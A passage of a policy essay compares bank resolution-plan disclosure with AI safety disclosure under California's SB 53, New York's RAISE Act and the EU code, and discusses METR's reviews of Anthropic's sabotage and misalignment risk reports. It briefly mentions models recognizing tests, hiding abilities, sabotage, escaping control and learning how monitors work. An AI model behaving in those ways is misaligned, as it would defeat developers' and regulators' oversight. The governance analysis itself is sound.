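Gould voted for the IDI proposal at the same meeting and did not mention its public sections when he explained his vote. The two votes can be reconciled, because he wants the public to see more of what supervisors do but sees little value in what banks write about their own hypothetical failures. Credit Suisse's case supports his view of the banks' writing, since the agencies' short announcement in 2022 was more informative than the bank's own summary. But the IDI proposal would also end the FDIC's judgments of whether banks' submissions are credible, so the FDIC would have no such judgments to disclose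 later.

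## Partial publication of AI safety documents compared with bank resolution plans

Companies that build the most capable AI models document how those models could cause a catastrophe and what they do to prevent one. As with resolution plans, they publish some of this documentation and withhold the rest. California and New York have passed laws on what these companies must publish, and the European Union has a code of practice that they can sign. Neither state's legislature mentioned resolution plans in its stated findings, so lawmakers may not have had banks in mind, and the comparison below is an inference from the two sets of rules.

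### The laws of California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

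The developer can redact only what it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

This redaction rule applies to passages that a developer removes from a published document. But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, and the rule does not cover information that a developer leaves out of a summary.

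SB 53 requires less public disclosure about models that a developer uses internally, sometimes before release. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed the internal assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law also does not require annual outside audits, although a July 2025 version would have required them from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

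New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote it, copies most of California's text, including the redaction clause and the confidential summaries. The main difference is that the summaries go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can consider further publication requirements and could make developers send it their frameworks.

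New York's lawmakers also dropped some stronger provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original Act would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol and that the final version omits outside audits. In both states, then, bargaining removed provisions that would have given an outsider a reason to examine the unredacted material.

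### The European code of practice

The EU's arrangement is closer to the one for banks because a regulator receives the full document. The code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

A developer that signs must write a report on each such model. In it, the developer must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test so that the regulator can interpret the results independently. The developer must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models,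 by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version on time.

The public gets only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The developer publishes it only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and recall them were due to start on August 2, 2026.

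### METR's reviews of Anthropic's unredacted reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let outsiders read unredacted risk reports and publish their opinions of them. Neither state requires this. The main reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR first reviewed a report on "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

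In that first report, Anthropic redacted details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how the models differed from one another. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. But two redacted points were material to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into a newer model, and some differences between two versions of that model. METR asked Anthropic to summarize both points. The final public version at least disclosed that Anthropic had shared this evidence with METR.

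The next review covered a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a draft on February 11, 2026. METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions and returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by March 3. On March 12, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised reports and advised readers to use the review of the original. This was a good decision, because a reader who saw only the final report would not have known what Anthropic first considered good enough.

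Anthropic's sabotage risk report had five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. It made the minor objections that one passage labeled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside.

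METR grades problems as minor, significant or critical, and reserves "critical" for those likely to change a report's main conclusion. It found no critical problems and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it found significant problems in several supporting arguments. Anthropic's evidence on the limits of the model's abilities came mainly from a small survey of employees. METR also worried that the model might recognize when someone was testing it, which would make its good behavior in tests less reassuring.

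In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey results provided little evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

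This is probably the closest anyone has come to a "not credible" finding about an AI developer. When the agencies make that finding about a bank, they are also judging the quality of its plan rather than the likelihood that the bank will fail.

METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the report's internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had extensive additional data from inside the company for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

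### The independence of the reviewers

METR needed Anthropic's cooperation for all of this, and the terms have varied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did not. In the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic had more control over the shorter evaluations that it publishes in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit that draft before METR approved the text, whereas the Federal Reserve does not let JPMorgan edit its feedback letter.

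Anthropic also decides when outsiders must review its risk reports. Its policy of July 2026 requires an outside review only if a report covers models that have passed a high threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can decide that a report meets the second condition. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer, according to the policy's history page (Anthropic 2026). GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports for their transparency, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

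Other developers have started to give outsiders similar access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and allowed METR more editorial independence than it had in earlier work.

### The two systems point by point

| Question | Bank group plans | California and New York | EU code | METR's reviews for Anthropic |
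|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the public sees? | The agencies list eleven items, and the bank writes them | The law lists the subjects, and the developer writes and redacts | The developer summarizes its own report | Anthropic writes and redacts, and METR can comment on the redactions |
| Who reads the whole document? | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Nobody outside the company has to | AI Office | METR, by agreement |
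| Does that reader publish a judgment on a named company? | Yes, since 2016 | No such reader | The code does not require it | Yes |
| What is the sanction? | Limits on growth and, eventually, forced sales | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Powers that include recalling a model | None |
| How long does a review take? | More than nine months for the 2015 and 2025 plans | No review required | No deadline in the code for the AI Office | About a month in early 2026 |

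One advantage of AI developers' redactions over banks' public sections is that when a developer blacks out a sentence and gives a reason, readers know that something is missing and roughly what kind of information it is. A bank's public section is a separate document, so it doesn't mark what the bank left for the confidential section. In its first review, METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Banks' public sections have never had an independent check of that kind.

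But the state laws give developers their own reason to be vague. A bank's lawyers worry that a specific sentence might weaken its claim to keep related details confidential. An AI developer that makes a specific commitment could be punished for breaking it, because both states penalize large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A promise to "test models regularly" is much safer than a promise to test them every month. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

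The sanctions differ in size and in what they punish. The agencies restricted Wells Fargo in 2016 because they thought its revised plan was still inadequate. California can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to publish a framework, lies about the one it has or ignores it, but not from one that publishes a weak framework and follows it. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to be covered.

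No one enforces METR's findings, but they have had some effect. An earlier draft of its 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, and METR noted that Anthropic had dealt with many of the original problems in its final report. In 2026 METR dropped another two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revision. Anthropic mostly changed arguments and evidence in a document, which a company can do in days. Banks, by contrast, had to build new models and reorganize subsidiaries, and some left such problems unsolved for years until the agencies threatened sanctions. METR's record is therefore weak evidence that criticism alone would persuade a developer to do something expensive, such as delay a release.

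Neither state requires any official to publish an opinion of a particular developer's safety. California will publish only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027. New York's annual reports, from 2028, can also include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of these models, unless it would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. That might allow comments on named companies, but the Act is unclear on this point.

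### The harm that disclosure could do

The banks' best argument for secrecy was that public criticism could cause a run. An AI developer has no depositors who can all withdraw their money at once. Customers and investors might leave after a bad report, but usually more slowly, and their departure would not cause the catastrophe the report was about.

Commercial secrecy is a closer parallel. Four of the five redactions that METR examined in early 2026 were for intellectual property. Competitors would benefit from knowing how Anthropic trains its models, much as a rival bank would from knowing how JPMorgan funds its subsidiaries. This is a small sample from one company, but it suggests that a developer's published reasons for redacting can be largely commercial even when the document is about catastrophic risk.

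The more serious danger is that a document about weak safeguards can help somebody get past them. For example, a report explaining which requests for help with a weapon got past a model's filters would be useful to people seeking that help. The models themselves may also pose a risk, because they learn from public text and might learn from a detailed report how their developer monitors them. Bank resolution plans don't carry this second risk, since a failing bank cannot evade its plan by reading it. METR's March review ends with a kind of marker that developers can use to keep a document out of training data.

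A bank or AI developer that has to publish every weakness may look for fewer of them. Still, Anthropic's documents are more open about bad news than most banks' public sections. In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. By contrast, Credit Suisse expressed much more confidence in its plan in its 2021 public section than the agencies did a year later.

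### Reviews that take months and models that last weeks

METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, of Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later on September 1, and of Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that on November 9. If a regulator took nine months to review the safety documents for Mythos 5, as the agencies did with the 2015 bank plans, it would finish in March 2027, after at least two newer versions had appeared.

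Faster reviews also have drawbacks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) used a minimal set of tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's more thorough work took longer. Its finding that some of the models of July 15 might have crossed the early warning threshold came out on November 5, sixteen weeks later and only four days before the evaluation of Mythos 5.2.

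A single AI regulator could avoid the negotiations between agencies that caused much of the delay for banks. But the agencies' staff needed two months just to review the plans individually, and a review that long would take up most of the time between two of Anthropic's recent releases.

A regulator could reduce the problem by reviewing a developer's methods instead of every model. The agencies do this with banks, whose trading positions change every day. They assess whether a bank is able to calculate its cash needs rather than whether its figure for a particular day was correct. Anthropic's policy already separates the two tasks to some extent, because the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and a system card with each new model. A review of the risk report could remain useful for several releases if the developer had to report promptly when a new model broke one of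 the report's assumptions. The EU code contains such a duty. This approach would not help much if abilities jumped suddenly between versions, which is when a quick review would matter most.

### An AI risk report divided by the logic of the 2011 rule

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. The table sorts the main subjects of that part, along with the list of changes from the introduction, as the 2011 rule would sort a bank's plan. The sorting is hypothetical, since no regulator has applied the rule to an AI developer.

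| Subject in Anthropic's report | Closest subject in a bank plan | Public section | Confidential section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Material entities | Names | Abilities and internal uses of each, especially if unreleased |
| Ways a model could cause harm | Assumptions about the failure | General description | Specific pathways |
| Argument that the risk is low | Resolution strategy | High-level outline | Evidence for each claim, including tests and training methods |
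| Review before a model's internal use | Governance of planning | Description of the process | Internal policies and the results of reviews |
| Monitoring of models in internal use | Management information systems | Description of the main systems | How well they performed in tests, and what they miss |
| Claude's review of the risk assessment | Results of practice exercises | Nothing | All of it |
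| Changes to Anthropic's policy since the last report | Changes since the last plan | Nothing | All of it |
| Limitations | Obstacles to the plan | Nothing | All of it |

Anthropic already publishes more than the 2011 rule would require. The contents page of the public version lists four limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also lists changes to the company's policy and Claude's review of the assessment. A regulator that copied the 2011 rule exactly would allow developers to withhold the parts most useful to a skeptical reader.

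A better criterion would be whether publishing a weakness would help someone cause harm or copy the product. The developer could publish the statement that models may recognize tests, since it wouldn't help an attacker misuse a model. A list of the actions that Anthropic's monitors failed to notice would have to stay in the confidential section, but the developer could publish how many such failures it had found. It might be tempted to shorten the confidential list to make the public number look better, so someone would have to read both versions, as METR has.

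### A finding that a regulator could publish

METR's May review contains enough public detail to show what a regulator's finding might look like. In this draft the criticisms are METR's, while the agency, the grade and the required actions are invented:

> The agency has reviewed the section on automated research in the developer's February 2026 risk report and found that it does not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is very low. The section relies partly on an employee survey that had too few participants and answer choices that were too coarse, and it counts one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Based on evidence from outside the report, the agency agrees that the risk is very low, so it considers the inadequate support a shortcoming. In its next risk report, the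 developer must correct the count, present a larger survey with more detailed answers, and include at least one measure that would give earlier warning of faster research. The agency will then publish its opinion of the changes.

The draft does not reveal how Anthropic trains or protects its models. It identifies the fault and what would fix it, whereas American Express apparently received less detail than that in 2026.

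The grade is debatable. If the agency could consider only the report, this would be a deficiency, because METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. The bank agencies were similarly strict with Wells Fargo, finding a deficiency over errors the bank had already corrected. Strictness makes sense for AI too, because a developer that reaches the right conclusion from bad evidence may well reach a wrong one next time, when its models will be more capable. But a deficiency would also set a deadline and could lead to sanctions over a risk that the agency itself thought very low, so a new regulator might reasonably prefer the milder grade.

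### Arguments for and against the comparison

The argument for treating banks as a precedent is that in both industries, a company writes an account of a disaster that has not happened, knows far more about the subject than its readers and benefits if they believe it is safe. Some of the details are too sensitive to publish, so readers cannot check the account themselves. The banks' experience suggests that a short published judgment from someone who has read everything can be more useful than a longer summary by the company. METR's May review is similar evidence from AI, since METR noticed that a survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", which few members of the public would have spotted.

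The numbers are also manageable. The agencies publish findings on eight American GSIBs, and only a few companies develop the most capable AI models.

The best objection to this comparison is that resolution plans and AI risk reports deal with different stages of a disaster. A bank writes a resolution plan on the assumption that it has already failed, to explain how to limit the damage. An AI developer writes a risk report to argue that a disaster is unlikely to happen at all. In that respect the report is more like the results of a bank examination, which supervisors normally keep secret. People can exploit a weakness in an AI model's safeguards immediately, whereas a deficiency in a resolution plan does little harm while the bank is healthy.

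This objection applies most strongly to specific weaknesses in security and in the filters that prevent misuse. It applies less to faults in an argument, such as the one METR found in May. A regulator could publish criticism of a developer's reasoning immediately and hold back criticism of its defenses until the developer had repaired them. The delay would need a limit, or developers would have a reason to postpone repairs.

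AI regulators would have less to measure against than the bank agencies, which could check whether a strategy would work under bankruptcy law and whether each subsidiary would have enough cash. No comparable body of law or accounting exists for judging whether a model might conceal its abilities. But the bank agencies never defined "credible" precisely, and they sometimes disagreed about the same plans. An AI regulator should expect similar disputes and would do well to publish them.

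The audience for disclosure also differs. A bank's creditors can charge it more interest if they dislike what they read, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no contract with the developer and cannot raise its borrowing costs. A published finding could help them only through politics, the courts or the developer's own employees. The market argument for disclosure is therefore even weaker for AI than it was for banks. The accountability argument is stronger, because bystanders have no other way to find out whether anyone competent has checked the developer's claims.
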